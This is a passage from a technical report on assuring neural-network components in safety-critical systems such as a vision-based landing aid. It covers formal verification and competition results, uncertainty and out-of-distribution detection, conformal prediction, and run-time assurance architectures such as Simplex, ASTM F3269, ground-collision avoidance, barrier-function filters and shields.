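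The table itself can supply that single property. In a later hybrid design, aerospace engineers divided the input range into boxes along the table's grid. For each box, they looked up the table's advice at the corners and tried to prove that the network always gives one of those answers inside the box. In flight, the aircraft uses the network in the boxes where the proof succeeded and the table in the others, so it stores only that part of the table. If the proof failed in 5% of the boxes, for example, the aircraft would store about 100 MB instead of the full 2 GB.

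This design makes the system usable even when the proof is incomplete. If the proof times out, the system needs some extra memory, but the safety argument has no gap. The engineers also don't need to define good advice, because they only have to show that the network agrees with a table whose safety they can argue separately. But the landing aid's team couldn't use this design, because no table lists the right answer for every picture of a runway.

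### What the best tools can prove

Researchers compare their tools every year in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). The organisers run every tool on equally expensive rented computers. Each problem consists of one network and one property, and whoever proposed the problem sets its time limit. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems, each within 116 seconds, including the ones on which Reluplex had run out of time.

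The winner, α,β-CROWN, uses bound propagation with branch and bound. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. That overall share is flattering, because 1,080 of the problems concern sentence classifiers with only about 4,000 parameters. The best results on individual sets of problems vary more:

| Task | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Best share solved |
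|---|---|---|---|
| Collision-avoidance advice (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 100% |
| Remaining life of an aircraft part | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 100% |
| Distance to a car in a generated picture | 500,000–68 million | 5 | 95% |
| Small pictures, simple networks | 575,000–1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 84% |
| Small pictures, 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 80% |

A tool can solve a problem by finding a counterexample, which shows that the network lacks the property. In the fourth row, the best tools solved 152 of 180 problems, but 127 of those solutions were counterexamples. The shares also don't apply to typical pictures. For CIFAR-100, the organisers removed every picture that a basic tool could already verify, so 80% is the share solved among the harder pictures.

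The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. Tools did better on some networks with tens of millions of parameters and five varying inputs than on much smaller networks with 3,072 varying inputs. A tool can divide the input range finely when only a few inputs vary, but not when thousands do. Small changes to many pixels also leave the tool unable to determine whether many ReLUs are active or inactive.

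For perception, the allowed changes are also tiny. One problem set uses networks trained specifically to be provable. The standard network for CIFAR-10 labels 83.5% of the pictures correctly. If every colour value may shift by up to 2 steps on the usual scale of 255, α,β-CROWN can prove that the network still gives the correct label for 66.0% of all pictures. A similar network that must tolerate shifts of up to 8 steps labels 57.2% correctly, and α,β-CROWN can prove this tolerance for 35.5% of all pictures. A 5% darkening, which was already too much for the Lipschitz certificates, is a shift of about 13 steps.

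Based on the 2023 competition, the National Academies judged that verification was "orders of magnitude behind" the best perception models, and that still seems right. The largest network in the 2026 competition was VGGNet-16, an image classifier from 2014 with 138 million parameters. The competition's object detector receives pictures of 52 by 52 pixels, and its designers replaced most of the original network with a much smaller one. The image transformers have two or three layers, whereas ordinary ones have twelve or more. If the landing aid's camera produces 4,000 by 3,000 pixels in three colours, each picture contains 36 million numbers, nearly 12,000 times as many as a CIFAR picture. A team could shrink the pictures first, but shrinking them much would leave a runway 2 km away only a few pixels wide.

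The tools are already good enough to use in real projects for controllers, surrogates and diagnostic functions with a few dozen inputs or fewer. Collins Aerospace contributed the aircraft-part problems to interest researchers in the needs of aviation. These problems include proving monotonicity as well as robustness, so a team can sometimes prove after training that an ordinary network has the monotonicity that a monotone network guarantees by design.

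### Real numbers and computer arithmetic

Most proofs treat the network as a formula over real numbers, but computers round every result. In the usual 64-bit arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 comes out as 0.30000000000000004, so a proof that the sum never exceeds 0.3 holds for real numbers but not on the computer. The rounding error also depends on the order of the additions, so a graphics processor and a flight processor can give slightly different outputs from the same weights.

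Rounding can affect the verifier too. Reluplex uses rounded arithmetic because exact fractions would be at least ten times slower. It measures the accumulated error after every 5,000 steps and restores its equations if the error exceeds one in a million. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that these checks increase confidence but don't guarantee soundness. PyRAT, one of the leading tools in the competition, accounts for rounding in its bounds when it runs on an ordinary processor, but not on a graphics processor.

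A practical remedy is to prove a slightly stricter bound than required. If the output must stay below 1, the team can prove that it stays below 0.99 and show separately that rounding on the flight processor adds less than 0.01. The proof should also use the installed model's weights, because rounding a weight from 0.0137 to 2/127 produces a different network, and a proof about the original doesn't apply to it.

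Verifiers also contain ordinary bugs. The competition's organisers counted 94 wrong results or missing counterexamples from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one from the winner. Vibecheck, which came second, had none, although its developers wrote it in two months with an AI coding assistant. An assessor would still want better evidence than a good competition result before relying on any of these tools.

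Two of the competition's problem sets are designed to catch faulty verifiers. One contains counterexamples that are hard to find, and the other encodes logical puzzles whose answers the organisers know in advance. Since 2026, a counterexample has had to meet the precondition exactly. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that narrowly missed it and could count contradictory answers as correct. A better remedy, which Ladner and colleagues name as a long-term goal, is to require a written proof with every positive result. A small, separate program could then check the proof, and an assessor would have to trust only that program.

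Some tools also report results that are not proofs. SobolBox samples many inputs and reports a property as true if its search finds no counterexample. For large networks, NNV can fall back on a statistical method, which gives a probabilistic guarantee. Such results may be useful evidence, but a team shouldn't present them as formal verification.

### A pedestrian has no formula

ACAS Xu's inputs are distances, angles and speeds, so engineers could write "the intruder is straight ahead" as a set of inequalities. But pedestrians, platforms and runways have no definition in terms of pixels, so a team can't give a solver a precondition such as "the picture contains a pedestrian".

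Local robustness avoids the problem by starting from pictures that people have already labelled. Proving it for 10,000 pictures of pedestrians covers only those pictures and ones nearly identical to them. The National Academies add that changes such as different weather often can't be described as simple changes to pixels.

One response is to describe the change physically. In the MetaRoom problems, researchers use a detailed three-dimensional scan of a room to calculate how a picture changes when the camera moves. The tool then has to prove that the label stays the same for every camera position in a given range. An engineer could put this property in a specification, but the range is about a hundredth of a millimetre, a distance the landing aid's aircraft covers in less than a millionth of a second.

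A more promising response is to use a second network, called a generator, that draws pictures from a few meaningful numbers. Researchers did this for a controller that uses a camera to steer a taxiing aircraft. Their generator takes the aircraft's sideways position, its heading and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings, and draws what the camera would see. They joined it to the controller to form one network, so the verifier deals with four inputs instead of thousands of pixels. A property can then refer to the aircraft's position, as in "if the aircraft is 3 metres left of the centreline, the controller steers right". The National Academies recommend this approach for changes such as weather.

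Such a proof covers only pictures the generator can produce. If the generator was trained on summer photographs, the proof doesn't apply to snow on the taxiway, however wide a range of generator inputs it covers. The team has to use sampling and statistics to compare the generated pictures with real ones. This moves the uncertainty from the controller to the generator, which is an improvement only if the generator is easier to check.

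### From one decision to a whole flight

Every property so far concerns a single decision, but accidents develop over a sequence of decisions. Suppose two aircraft are flying straight at each other, and either a strong left turn or a strong right turn would avoid the collision. If a network switched between advising left and right every second, each piece of advice would be acceptable on its own, but the aircraft would still collide. Katz and colleagues left it to future work to show that following the networks' advice keeps aircraft apart.

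Reachability analysis addresses this by tracking a set of states through time. It starts with every state in which the system might begin, bounds the network's possible outputs, and uses a model of the physics to calculate a set containing every state that could follow. It repeats this for each later step. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the system is safe for the period the analysis covers.

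For example, suppose an aircraft starts up to 10 metres from the centreline and a network corrects its sideways position once a second. If a verifier has proved that each correction removes between 40% and 60% of the offset, the aircraft will be within 6 metres of the centreline after one second, 3.6 metres after two, and about 2.2 metres after three.

The analysis is very sensitive to loose bounds. If the verifier bounded the correction only to within 6 metres in either direction, the set would have to include an aircraft that was 10 metres to the left and moved 6 metres further left. The set would grow to 16 metres after one second and, with corrections of up to 60% of that distance, to about 26 metres after two. This is the same mistake as subtracting the two ReLUs as if they were unrelated, but here the error grows at every step. Several of the competition's tools, including NNV and CORA,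 can analyse closed loops, and much of the research behind them aims to keep these sets small.

Engineers can avoid following the set through time if they find a quantity that shrinks at every step, such as the size of the offset in this example. A proof about a single step then covers a flight of any length. Control engineers call such a quantity a Lyapunov function. They can train a network to find one, then verify it like any other network. The 2026 competition included certificates of this general kind for control tasks with two to six state variables, and three tools solved all 12 problems.

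A closed-loop proof depends on the accuracy of its model of the physics. In another of the competition's problem sets, the researchers replaced the equations of a small quadrotor drone with a trained network that approximates them, to make verification easier. The resulting proof applies to the approximation, so someone still has to bound how much the approximation differs from the real drone.

The model also has to include disturbances. If gusts can push the aircraft in the example sideways by up to 1 metre each second, the offset eventually settles within 2.5 metres instead of shrinking to zero. At 2.5 metres, the 40% correction is 1 metre, which exactly cancels the strongest gust. This bound grows in proportion to the gust strength. At 9 metres per second it reaches 22.5 metres, the edge of a 45-metre runway, so the team would have to write the wind limit into the operating domain.

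## Detecting inputs the learned component cannot handle

A proof about a trained network covers only a stated set of inputs, and a camera in flight will sometimes take pictures outside that set. The landing aid's team therefore wants the component to recognise when its answer may be wrong, because withholding an estimate is usually far less dangerous than giving a wrong one. The National Academies want engineers to be able to guarantee that a component is accurate whenever it reports low uncertainty. The methods below can support such a claim on average, but not for an individual picture.

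### Noise, ignorance and unfamiliar pictures

A network's answer can be uncertain because the picture is noisy. For example, fog may blur the runway's edges so much that one picture fits several positions of the aircraft. This is aleatoric uncertainty, and more training data won't reduce it. The answer can also be uncertain because the training data included too few similar cases, such as night landings. This is epistemic uncertainty, which more data would reduce. In flight, the aid should withhold its estimate in both cases, but the team needs to know the cause to decide whether to improve the sensor or collect more data.

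Developers try to separate the two with an ensemble, a group of networks trained for the same task from different random starting weights. Suppose two networks each estimate the probability that a strip of tarmac is the runway. On one picture, both answer 50%. On another, one answers 100% and the other 0%. The average is 50% both times, but the networks agree that the first picture is ambiguous and contradict each other on the second. Entropy, which is 0 bits for a certain answer and 1 bit for an even choice between two, expresses this as

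entropy of the average answer = average entropy of the answers + disagreement

For the first picture this gives 1 = 1 + 0, which is all noise, and for the second 1 = 0 + 1, which is all ignorance. Real networks separate noise from ignorance less cleanly. In tests on ImageNet, *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) found that estimates of the two rose and fell together much more than the true quantities did.

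A network should be able to handle some pictures that are unlike its training data. Valentin imagines an eagle in the corner of a runway picture, when no training picture contained an eagle. The network should still find the runway. A network can also fail on familiar pictures. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) points out that even the training set often contains examples that the finished model gets wrong.

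Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, therefore distinguish three kinds of monitor, which they illustrate with runway detection:

| Monitor | What it checks | Example for the landing aid | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating domain | Whether conditions are within the approved limits | Rain of 6 mm an hour, against a limit of 4 | Errors in permitted conditions |
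| Out-of-distribution | Whether the input resembles the training data | Snow, when no training picture had any | Errors on familiar pictures |
| Out-of-model-scope | Whether the model is likely to be wrong | Corners that fit no real runway | Wrong answers that look normal |

In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) warn that very good out-of-distribution detection results can give a false impression of safety. They recommend judging a monitor by the wrong predictions it discards.

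### Calibration and ensembles

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match the observed frequencies, so that answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. Many networks are overconfident. A simple correction, called temperature scaling, is to divide the network's scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. For example, scores of 4 for "runway" and 0 for "taxiway" give 98% confidence in the runway, but dividing them by 2 reduces this to 88%. The team needs little data to choose the constant, and the correction never changes which answer scores highest.

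Calibration alone is a weak property, since a forecaster who announced the same chance of rain every day would be calibrated if that chance matched the yearly average. Valentin warns that a model could also look calibrated on average while being too cautious by day and too confident at dusk. He proposes testing subgroups such as day and dusk separately, and calculates that a test with a 10% error margin needs about 10,000 samples per subgroup to reject fewer than 1% of perfectly calibrated models.

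In *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025), Valentin, Katz and colleagues trained a network to locate the four corners of a runway and to give a standard deviation, or typical error, for each coordinate. The best version was off by half a pixel on average. The version they examined for calibration was slightly overconfident, and they suggest that a safety-critical system might increase its standard deviations by about 20%. They also warn that the network may be confident and badly wrong on pictures unlike its training data, so a separate check for such pictures is needed even if the network is well calibrated on familiar ones.

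Disagreement within an ensemble is one such check. If networks that all fit the training data give very different answers, at least some of them must be wrong. But they may also agree on a wrong answer, especially if they learned it from the same badly labelled pictures. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, add that more training data reduces this disagreement even on unfamiliar inputs. In their experiment with a related technique, detection got worse as the training set grew.

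### How well out-of-distribution detectors work

Most detectors reuse the network that they are supposed to guard. Some measure how far its internal values are from those it produced in training. Others raise an alarm when its confidence is low. Li and colleagues argue that neither measurement answers the right question, because a network trained to tell cats from dogs has no reason to learn what distinguishes both from aeroplanes. They trained one on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and used its internal values to detect pictures of dogs. The detector gave a dog a higher alarm score than a familiar picture only 53.7% of the time, when guessing would achieve 50%. (This percentage, written as 0.537, is the AUROC, the usual measure of a detector's quality.)

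They also tested 14 networks trained on ImageNet. When set to accept 95% of familiar pictures, detectors based on confidence accepted, on average, more than 60% of unfamiliar ones. Larger models and more varied training data helped, but slowly. Training a network to be unsure about a collection of strange pictures improved most detection scores but reduced accuracy by more than 10% on altered versions of familiar pictures. This would be a bad trade for a landing aid if it made the network less accurate in rain.

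Other recent benchmarks give little reason to expect that a good detector in one setting will be good in another:

- *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) found that the best detector changes with the data that count as familiar. It also found a picture that appeared both in ImageNet and in a set of supposedly unfamiliar pictures, so some benchmark scores are themselves unreliable.
- *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that detectors still do well on standard tests with CIFAR-10, but their scores barely distinguish one kind of unfamiliar input from another. An alarm therefore doesn't tell the system what is wrong.
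- *ODP-Bench* (2025) tested ten methods that predict how accurate a model will be on unlabelled new data, using 1,444 models and 29 data sets. The methods worked for some changes, such as artificial noise, but not for all real ones.

A team that tests its detector only on computer-generated fog should therefore not assume that it will work in real fog.

A newer idea is to check how the network reached its estimate, rather than whether the image resembles its training data. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes identifying the internal features a landing network relies on and discarding any estimate made without them. This could catch a confident estimate that the network made without recognising a runway, as long as the researchers have identified the right features.

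### Conformal prediction, step by step

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a range that contains the true value at a chosen rate. It works with any model. For the landing aid's estimate of sideways position, the procedure is:

1. Train the network and then leave it unchanged.
2. Collect *n* new approaches for calibration, with the true position known throughout.
3. Record the largest error in each approach, in metres.
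4. Choose an acceptable miss rate α, sort the errors from smallest to largest, and take the one in place *k* = (1 − α)(*n* + 1), rounded up. Call it *q*.
5. In flight, report the estimate plus or minus *q* metres.

Suppose α is 1 in 10 and the team has nine calibration approaches. Then *k* = 0.9 × 10 = 9, so *q* is the largest of the nine errors. A tenth approach is equally likely to take any place in the combined ranking of ten, so it has a 1 in 10 chance of having the largest error of all and falling outside the range. In general, as Marques (2023), in *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction*, sets out, if no two errors are equal,

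1 − α ≤ P(true value lies in the range) < 1 − α + 1/(*n* + 1)

The argument assumes that the calibration approaches and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have occurred is equally likely. It holds even if the network is bad, but the range will then be wide. Step 3 takes a single error from each approach because frames from one approach are not exchangeable with frames from the next.

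The calculation also sets a minimum amount of data. Place *k* must exist, so (1 − α)(*n* + 1) can't exceed *n*, and therefore

*n* ≥ (1 − α)/α

A miss rate of 1 in 1,000 needs at least 0.999/0.001 = 999 approaches. With 998, *k* would be 999, but there is no 999th error, so the only valid range is unlimited. The landing aid's allowance of 1 in 10,000 would need at least 9,999 approaches.

Even 999 approaches are enough only on average across the calibration sets the team might have collected. Marques derives how the miss rate varies between sets. With 999 approaches, there is a 37% chance that the true rate is worse than 1 in 1,000, and a 5% chance that it is worse than 3 in 1,000. To be 95% confident that the rate is no worse than 1 in 1,000, the team would need 2,995 approaches. A standard tutorial, *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*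 (2021), recommends about 1,000 examples for most purposes, but it illustrates this with a 90% target, for which 1,000 examples typically achieve between 88% and 92%.

If *q* is the same for every picture, the range is always equally wide, so it can't show which pictures are difficult. The team can fix this by dividing each calibration error by the standard deviation that the network gave for that picture. If the resulting *q* is 4, a standard deviation of 3 metres gives a range of ±12 metres, which fits on a 45-metre-wide runway when the estimate is near the centreline. A standard deviation of 8 metres gives ±32 metres, which is wider than the runway, so the aid should withhold the estimate.

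Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, some of them from Airbus, applied conformal prediction to networks that draw a box around the runway (*Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, 2025). They adjust the box to meet a risk level the user chooses.

### What the average hides

The guarantee is an average over all inputs (marginal coverage). Low sun on a wet runway occurs in 1 approach in 200. If a range misses the true position in 1 approach in 1,000 overall, and every miss occurs in those conditions, it would miss in 1 in 5 of those approaches. At the rainy airport with the west-facing runway, where 1 approach in 10 meets those conditions, the same range would miss in 1 approach in 50.

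A certifier would prefer a guarantee for each set of conditions. But *Conditional Predictive Inference for General Structured Data with Group Symmetries* (2026) cites a proof that, without assumptions about the data, no method can give an exact guarantee for every value of a continuous input unless it produces trivial ranges. The practical alternative is to calibrate separately for a few important conditions, each with its own data. Guaranteeing a rate of 1 in 1,000 in low sun therefore requires 999 approaches in low sun. With 300 approaches, the lowest rate that can be guaranteed is 1 in 301.

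### When conditions change

Moving an aircraft to a new airport breaks the assumption of exchangeability. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) measures the effect of breaking this assumption in a case study of COVID-19. The predicted ranges or sets of answers were meant to contain the true answer 90% of the time. On validation data, they did so between 83.6% and 99.9% of the time, depending on the task. After the shift, they did so between 12% and 100% of the time. Standard statistical tests detected a shift in every task but could not distinguish the tasks where the predictions failed from those where they still worked.

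If the team knows how the conditions have changed, it can give more weight to calibration examples of conditions that have become more common. When low sun goes from 1 approach in 200 to 1 in 10, each low-sun example gets a weight of 20. With this weighting, the team needs about 20,000 calibration approaches instead of 999 to get a limited range in low sun at a miss rate of 1 in 1,000. Weighting cannot make up for a condition that is missing from the calibration data.

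Adaptive conformal inference doesn't require the team to know what changed. It widens the range after every miss and narrows it slightly after every success, so the long-run miss rate returns to the target. In the COVID-19 study it restored the average miss rate, but the answers became much less informative. The method also needs the true answer soon after each prediction. The National Academies note that a car can get this, because within seconds it observes where a pedestrian went. For the landing aid, however, the miss that triggers the correction might be an accident. A range that adjusts itself in service may also conflict with the regulators' initial requirement that components stay fixed after approval.

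In *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026) recalibrate on new, unlabelled data, using the model's own predictions as labels. They prove a minimum coverage if the size of the shift is limited. In tests on small images, the method reduced the loss of coverage but produced larger prediction sets. All these methods replace exchangeability with another assumption, which the safety argument has to justify.

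### Misses, false alarms and availability

Any detector needs a threshold, and a stricter one catches more errors but rejects more good inputs. Suppose the landing network is wrong in 1 approach in 1,000, ten times its allowance. A detector with an AUROC of 0.95 gives each approach an alarm score, and the scores of good and wrong approaches follow bell curves of equal width. With 500 landings a day, the team can choose among these thresholds:

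| Good approaches rejected | Wrong approaches caught | Wrong and undetected | False alarms per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 61% | 1 in 2,500 | 10 |
| 15% | 90% | 1 in 10,000 | 75 |
| 50% | 99% | 1 in 100,000 | 250 |

The 2% threshold leaves four times as many undetected errors as allowed. To meet the allowance, the aid would have to reject about one good approach in seven. Even at 2%, only about 1 alarm in 34 would be genuine, so crews might learn to ignore the alarms.

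The false alarms are also unlikely to be spread evenly. If fog occurs in 1 approach in 50, a detector that rejects 2% of good inputs could be rejecting every foggy approach and no others. The aid would then be unavailable in fog, when pilots have trouble seeing the runway for themselves. If the 2% applied to each frame rather than each approach, errors were independent, and any rejected frame raised an alarm, practically every approach of 1,000 frames would have a false alarm.

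Rejecting more inputs doesn't always make the system safer, because a withheld estimate is minor only while the crew have another way to land. For an aircraft short of fuel, with fog at every airport within reach, losing the aid could be as dangerous as a wrong estimate. The hazard analysis should therefore set a limit on false alarms as well as on misses, and state it separately for the conditions in which the function matters most. (What the aircraft does after an alarm is a question of architecture, which the next section takes up.)

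A detector's catch rate is also hard to demonstrate, because the team can only measure it on errors. To claim with 95% confidence that the detector catches at least 90% of errors, the team must test it on 29 independent errors, and it must catch them all. At one error per 1,000 approaches, that takes about 29,000 approaches, and a network that makes fewer errors would need more. Teams can create errors artificially, but the result applies only to errors of that kind.

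### Who checks the detector?

If the detector is a neural network, an assessor can object that it needs the same assurance as the component it guards. Christensen and colleagues excluded neural detectors from their work on operating domains because such a detector would need an operating domain of its own. The National Academies add that novelty detection relies on training data that vary in every important way that new inputs will, and nobody can check this before deployment.

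The objection is serious, but it doesn't rule out using a detector, because the detector's task can be easier than the network's. In the example above, it has to catch only nine errors in ten. That figure is useful only if the team measures it on the network's own errors, since a detector that fails on the same inputs as the network will miss those errors. There are three ways to make the detector's failures less dependent on the network's.

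**Simpler detectors.** Christensen and colleagues compute bell-shaped scores with a fixed formula that engineers can review. The score falls gradually, so the system can warn the crew before the aircraft leaves its operating domain. But the formula works on a short list of measurements, such as speed and height, so it won't detect glare unless one of them measures it.

**Independent sensors.** Radar and lidar fail in different conditions from a camera, so they can expose errors that the camera can't. Dario and colleagues caution that complex vision tasks often have no straightforward alternative to a neural network, which makes an independent check hard to build. Satellite navigation could check the landing aid's position estimate, but not if the aid is meant to replace satellite navigation when that fails.

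**Physical consistency checks.** Valentin and colleagues adapted a method satellite navigation receivers use to detect faulty satellite signals. The software takes the four runway corners marked by the network, finds the aircraft position and orientation that fit them best, and calculates where the corners should appear from there. It divides each difference between the marked and calculated corners by the network's estimated standard deviation, then sums the squares, with a correction for the fitting. A large total means no possible position explains all four corners.

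Four corners give eight coordinates, and the aircraft's position and orientation account for six, which leaves two for checking consistency. If the standard deviations are right, the chance that a good picture exceeds a threshold *s* is e^(−*s*/2), so a threshold of 7.8 rejects 2% of good pictures. If the true errors are 20% larger than the network's standard deviations imply, as they roughly were in the calibration test, the same threshold rejects 6.6%. Standard deviations that are too large are more dangerous than ones that are too small, because they hide real faults. The check is conventional code, but it depends on numbers that the network learned to produce.

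Valentin and colleagues tested the check on predictions they had shifted by 184 metres to imitate a network that misplaces the far end of the runway. The totals for these faulty predictions were clearly separate from the normal ones. The check gets weaker when the errors at the corners are correlated, and it fails completely if all four corners move together in a way that matches another possible position. This happens if the network mistakes the parallel taxiway of the same size for the runway, and only information from outside the picture can reveal that mistake.

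## Containing the learned component during operation

When the landing aid's monitor raises an alarm, the aircraft still has to be flown safely, and run-time assurance sets the response in advance. A trusted part of the system monitors an untrusted part during operation, and limits or replaces it before it can cause harm. This is the most direct borrowing from conventional engineering, because engineers have to assure only the trusted part, which they can keep simple, and don't have to understand the network. They do have to define danger in terms that a simple program can check, and find an action that reliably moves the system away from it.

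### A simple controller in reserve

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed the best-known form, the Simplex architecture, in the 1990s so that operators could upgrade control software without having to trust the upgrade. It pairs a complex controller, designed to perform as well as possible, with a simple, fully verified one that can do the job safely but less well. A decision module, also verified, chooses which controller runs the machine.

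Most of the difficulty is in the switching rule. In the chemical plant whose learned optimiser adjusts the temperature, suppose the reactor must never exceed 200 °C and the simple controller can only apply full cooling. The temperature can still climb by up to 8 degrees after full cooling starts. The decision module checks the thermometer once a second, the temperature can climb by 1 degree between checks, and the thermometer may read 2 degrees low. The module therefore has to switch at a reading of 200 − 8 − 1 − 2 = 189 °C. A rule that switched at 200 °C would act too late, even though it seems to match the requirement.

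More generally, the module has to keep the system within its recoverable set, the states from which the simple controller can still keep it safe. That set usually depends on more than the most obvious variable. If the optimiser can use up the cooling water, full cooling may fail at any temperature, so the module also has to monitor the water level. The module also needs a rule for when to return control to the optimiser. If it did so at 188 °C, the optimiser could push the reactor straight back to 189 °C, and control would keep switching between the two controllers.

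The drawback of this protection is that the optimiser can never use the range between 189 and 200 °C. A rule based on both the temperature and how fast it is rising could allow the optimiser to use some of that range, but would be harder to verify.

### The ASTM practice for unmanned aircraft

The standards body ASTM has turned this idea into a practice numbered F3269. The current edition, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021), names five parts. They fit the chemical plant as well as an aircraft:

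| Part | Job | In the chemical plant | In ground-collision avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex Function | Does the work, without assurance | Learned optimiser | Pilot |
| Input Manager | Checks data before the other parts use them | Compares two thermometers | Checks position and speed |
| Safety Monitor | Decides when to intervene | Applies the 189 °C rule | Compares the predicted path with a terrain map |
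| Switch | Passes on one source of commands | Selects optimiser or cooling | Selects pilot or recovery |
| Recovery Function | Returns the system to a safe state | Full cooling | Rolls upright and pulls up |

Every part except the Complex Function must meet the assurance level that the safety assessment requires. For the landing aid, the monitor, the switch and the recovery function could all need to meet Level A. This is expensive, but engineers already know how to do it.

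ASTM counts a hazard as covered only if the monitor can detect it and a recovery function can deal with it. If the plant's monitor measures temperature and pressure but full cooling can't relieve the pressure, the system covers only overheating. ASTM also treats any breach of the predefined safety bounds as a failure of the run-time assurance system, even if the Complex Function caused it.

The 2017 edition warned that repeated recoveries in one mission might show that the Complex Function wasn't working properly. A plant that switched to full cooling five times a day would be safe in theory, but each switch is a demand on the recovery function, which has its own failure rate.

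ASTM lets applicants use run-time assurance instead of conventional design-time assurance or together with it. *Run Time Assurance as an Alternate Concept to Contemporary Development Assurance Processes* (Peterson, DeVore and colleagues, 2020), a NASA contractor report, also presents it as an alternative. *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020), a set of Collins Aerospace slides that follows the 2017 edition, shows why the approach appeals for machine learning. The learned component may still have unexpected behaviors, but the architecture keeps them from affecting safety. Collins would ideally verify the architecture with formal methods, since proofs about it are far easier than proofs about the network.

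NASA researchers have flown such a system. Ancel et al. (2024) tested small drones with a risk-assessment layer that ran independently of the unassured autopilot. When the assessed risk was too high, either the software or the pilot carried out a contingency plan.

### Ground-collision avoidance on fighter aircraft

The strongest working precedent is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which doesn't use machine learning. It protects fighter pilots, who sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, distracted or unconscious after a hard turn. The system continually predicts the path the aircraft would take if it began recovering immediately, and compares that path with a stored terrain map. Just before recovery would become impossible, it takes control, rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up at about 5 g, and then returns control to the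 pilot. ASTM's run-time assurance standard uses ground-collision avoidance as its first example, and the 2021 edition explicitly allows a human to be the Complex Function.

Suppose the aircraft is diving at 30 degrees and 200 m/s. If it needs one second to roll upright, it loses 100 metres of height. Pulling out at 5 g takes about another 135 metres. The system therefore has to act at about 235 metres above the ground, plus a margin for errors in the map and the measured position. Acting at 1,000 metres would be safer against collisions, but it would interrupt ordinary low flying, and pilots would switch the system off.

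The US Air Force began to field Auto GCAS on its F-16s in 2014 and has since credited it with saving more than ten pilots. In 2016, it pulled an F-16 out of a steep dive after the student pilot had passed out. These saves are good evidence that a simple guard can overrule a complex controller at the right moment. They are weaker evidence about how often such a guard fails, because a count of saves leaves out the times it should have acted and didn't.

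The problem also suits a guard unusually well because the ground doesn't move, surveyors have mapped it, and one manoeuvre works nearly everywhere. Even on an airliner the calculation would change, because an aircraft designed for 2.5 g would need about 350 metres for the same pull-out.

### Filters that change an action as little as possible

A switch gives the complex controller either full control or none. A safety filter instead leaves safe actions unchanged and replaces each unsafe one with the nearest safe action. It resembles the projection that kept two pumps within their power supply's limit, except that the limit now depends on the system's state.

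Engineers often define the limit with a control barrier function *h*, which measures the remaining safety margin. It is positive in safe states and zero at the edge. The filter accepts an action only if

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α*h*

where α is a positive constant. The margin may shrink, but it has to shrink more slowly as it gets smaller, so it never goes below zero. With α = 0.5 per second, the system may use up its margin at a rate of at most half the remaining margin per second.

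Consider a car approaching a stationary obstacle. At speed *v* and with brakes that deliver *a*, it needs *v*²/2*a* to stop. At 20 m/s and 5 m/s², that is 400/10 = 40 metres. If the obstacle is a distance *D* away, the margin is

*h* = *D* − *v*²/2*a*

When the car brakes at a rate *b*, the distance falls by *v* each second and the stopping distance falls by *vb*/*a*. The margin therefore changes at the rate −*v* + *vb*/*a*. Putting this into the inequality gives the least braking that the filter will accept:

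*b* ≥ *a*(1 − α*h*/*v*)

| Distance at 20 m/s | Margin *h* | What the filter requires |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 60 m | Accelerate by no more than 2.5 m/s² |
| 80 m | 40 m | Don't accelerate |
| 60 m | 20 m | Brake at 2.5 m/s² or more |
| 40 m | 0 m | Brake at 5 m/s² |

If a learned driving policy commands 1 m/s² of braking at 60 metres, the filter raises the braking to 2.5 m/s², but it would leave a command of 4 m/s² unchanged. A Simplex switch would have left the policy in control until 40 metres and then braked as hard as the car could.

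The guarantee depends on the numbers in the formula. On a wet road the brakes may deliver only 3 m/s², and the car then needs 67 metres to stop. If it starts braking at 40 metres, it will hit the obstacle at about 13 m/s. If the road is dry but the sensor overstates the distance by 5 metres, the filter can let the car reach the obstacle at 7 m/s while its calculations show no violation. Engineers can design for the worst case by assuming 3 m/s², a 5-metre sensor error and a half-second delay, which together increase the braking distance from 40 to 82 metres, but the car will then often brake unnecessarily.

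The car's margin is a one-line formula, but finding a suitable *h* for a machine with a dozen interacting quantities is a research problem. As with Lyapunov functions, engineers can train a network to serve as *h* and then verify it.

### Shields for reinforcement learning

A shield blocks dangerous actions that a reinforcement learning agent would otherwise try while it learns. Engineers specify the forbidden states and build a simplified finite-state model that lists everything that could follow each action. A program then works backwards from the forbidden states to find every action that could make one of them unavoidable. During operation, the agent may choose any of the remaining actions.

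Suppose an agent controls the inlet valve of a tank that holds 10 units of water. An open valve adds up to 2 units a minute, and once open it must stay open for three minutes to protect its motor. Three minutes can add 6 units, so the shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 4. Without the shield, an agent that planned only one minute ahead might open the valve at 7 units, because the tank would then hold at most 9, but the tank could overflow before the valve was allowed to close.

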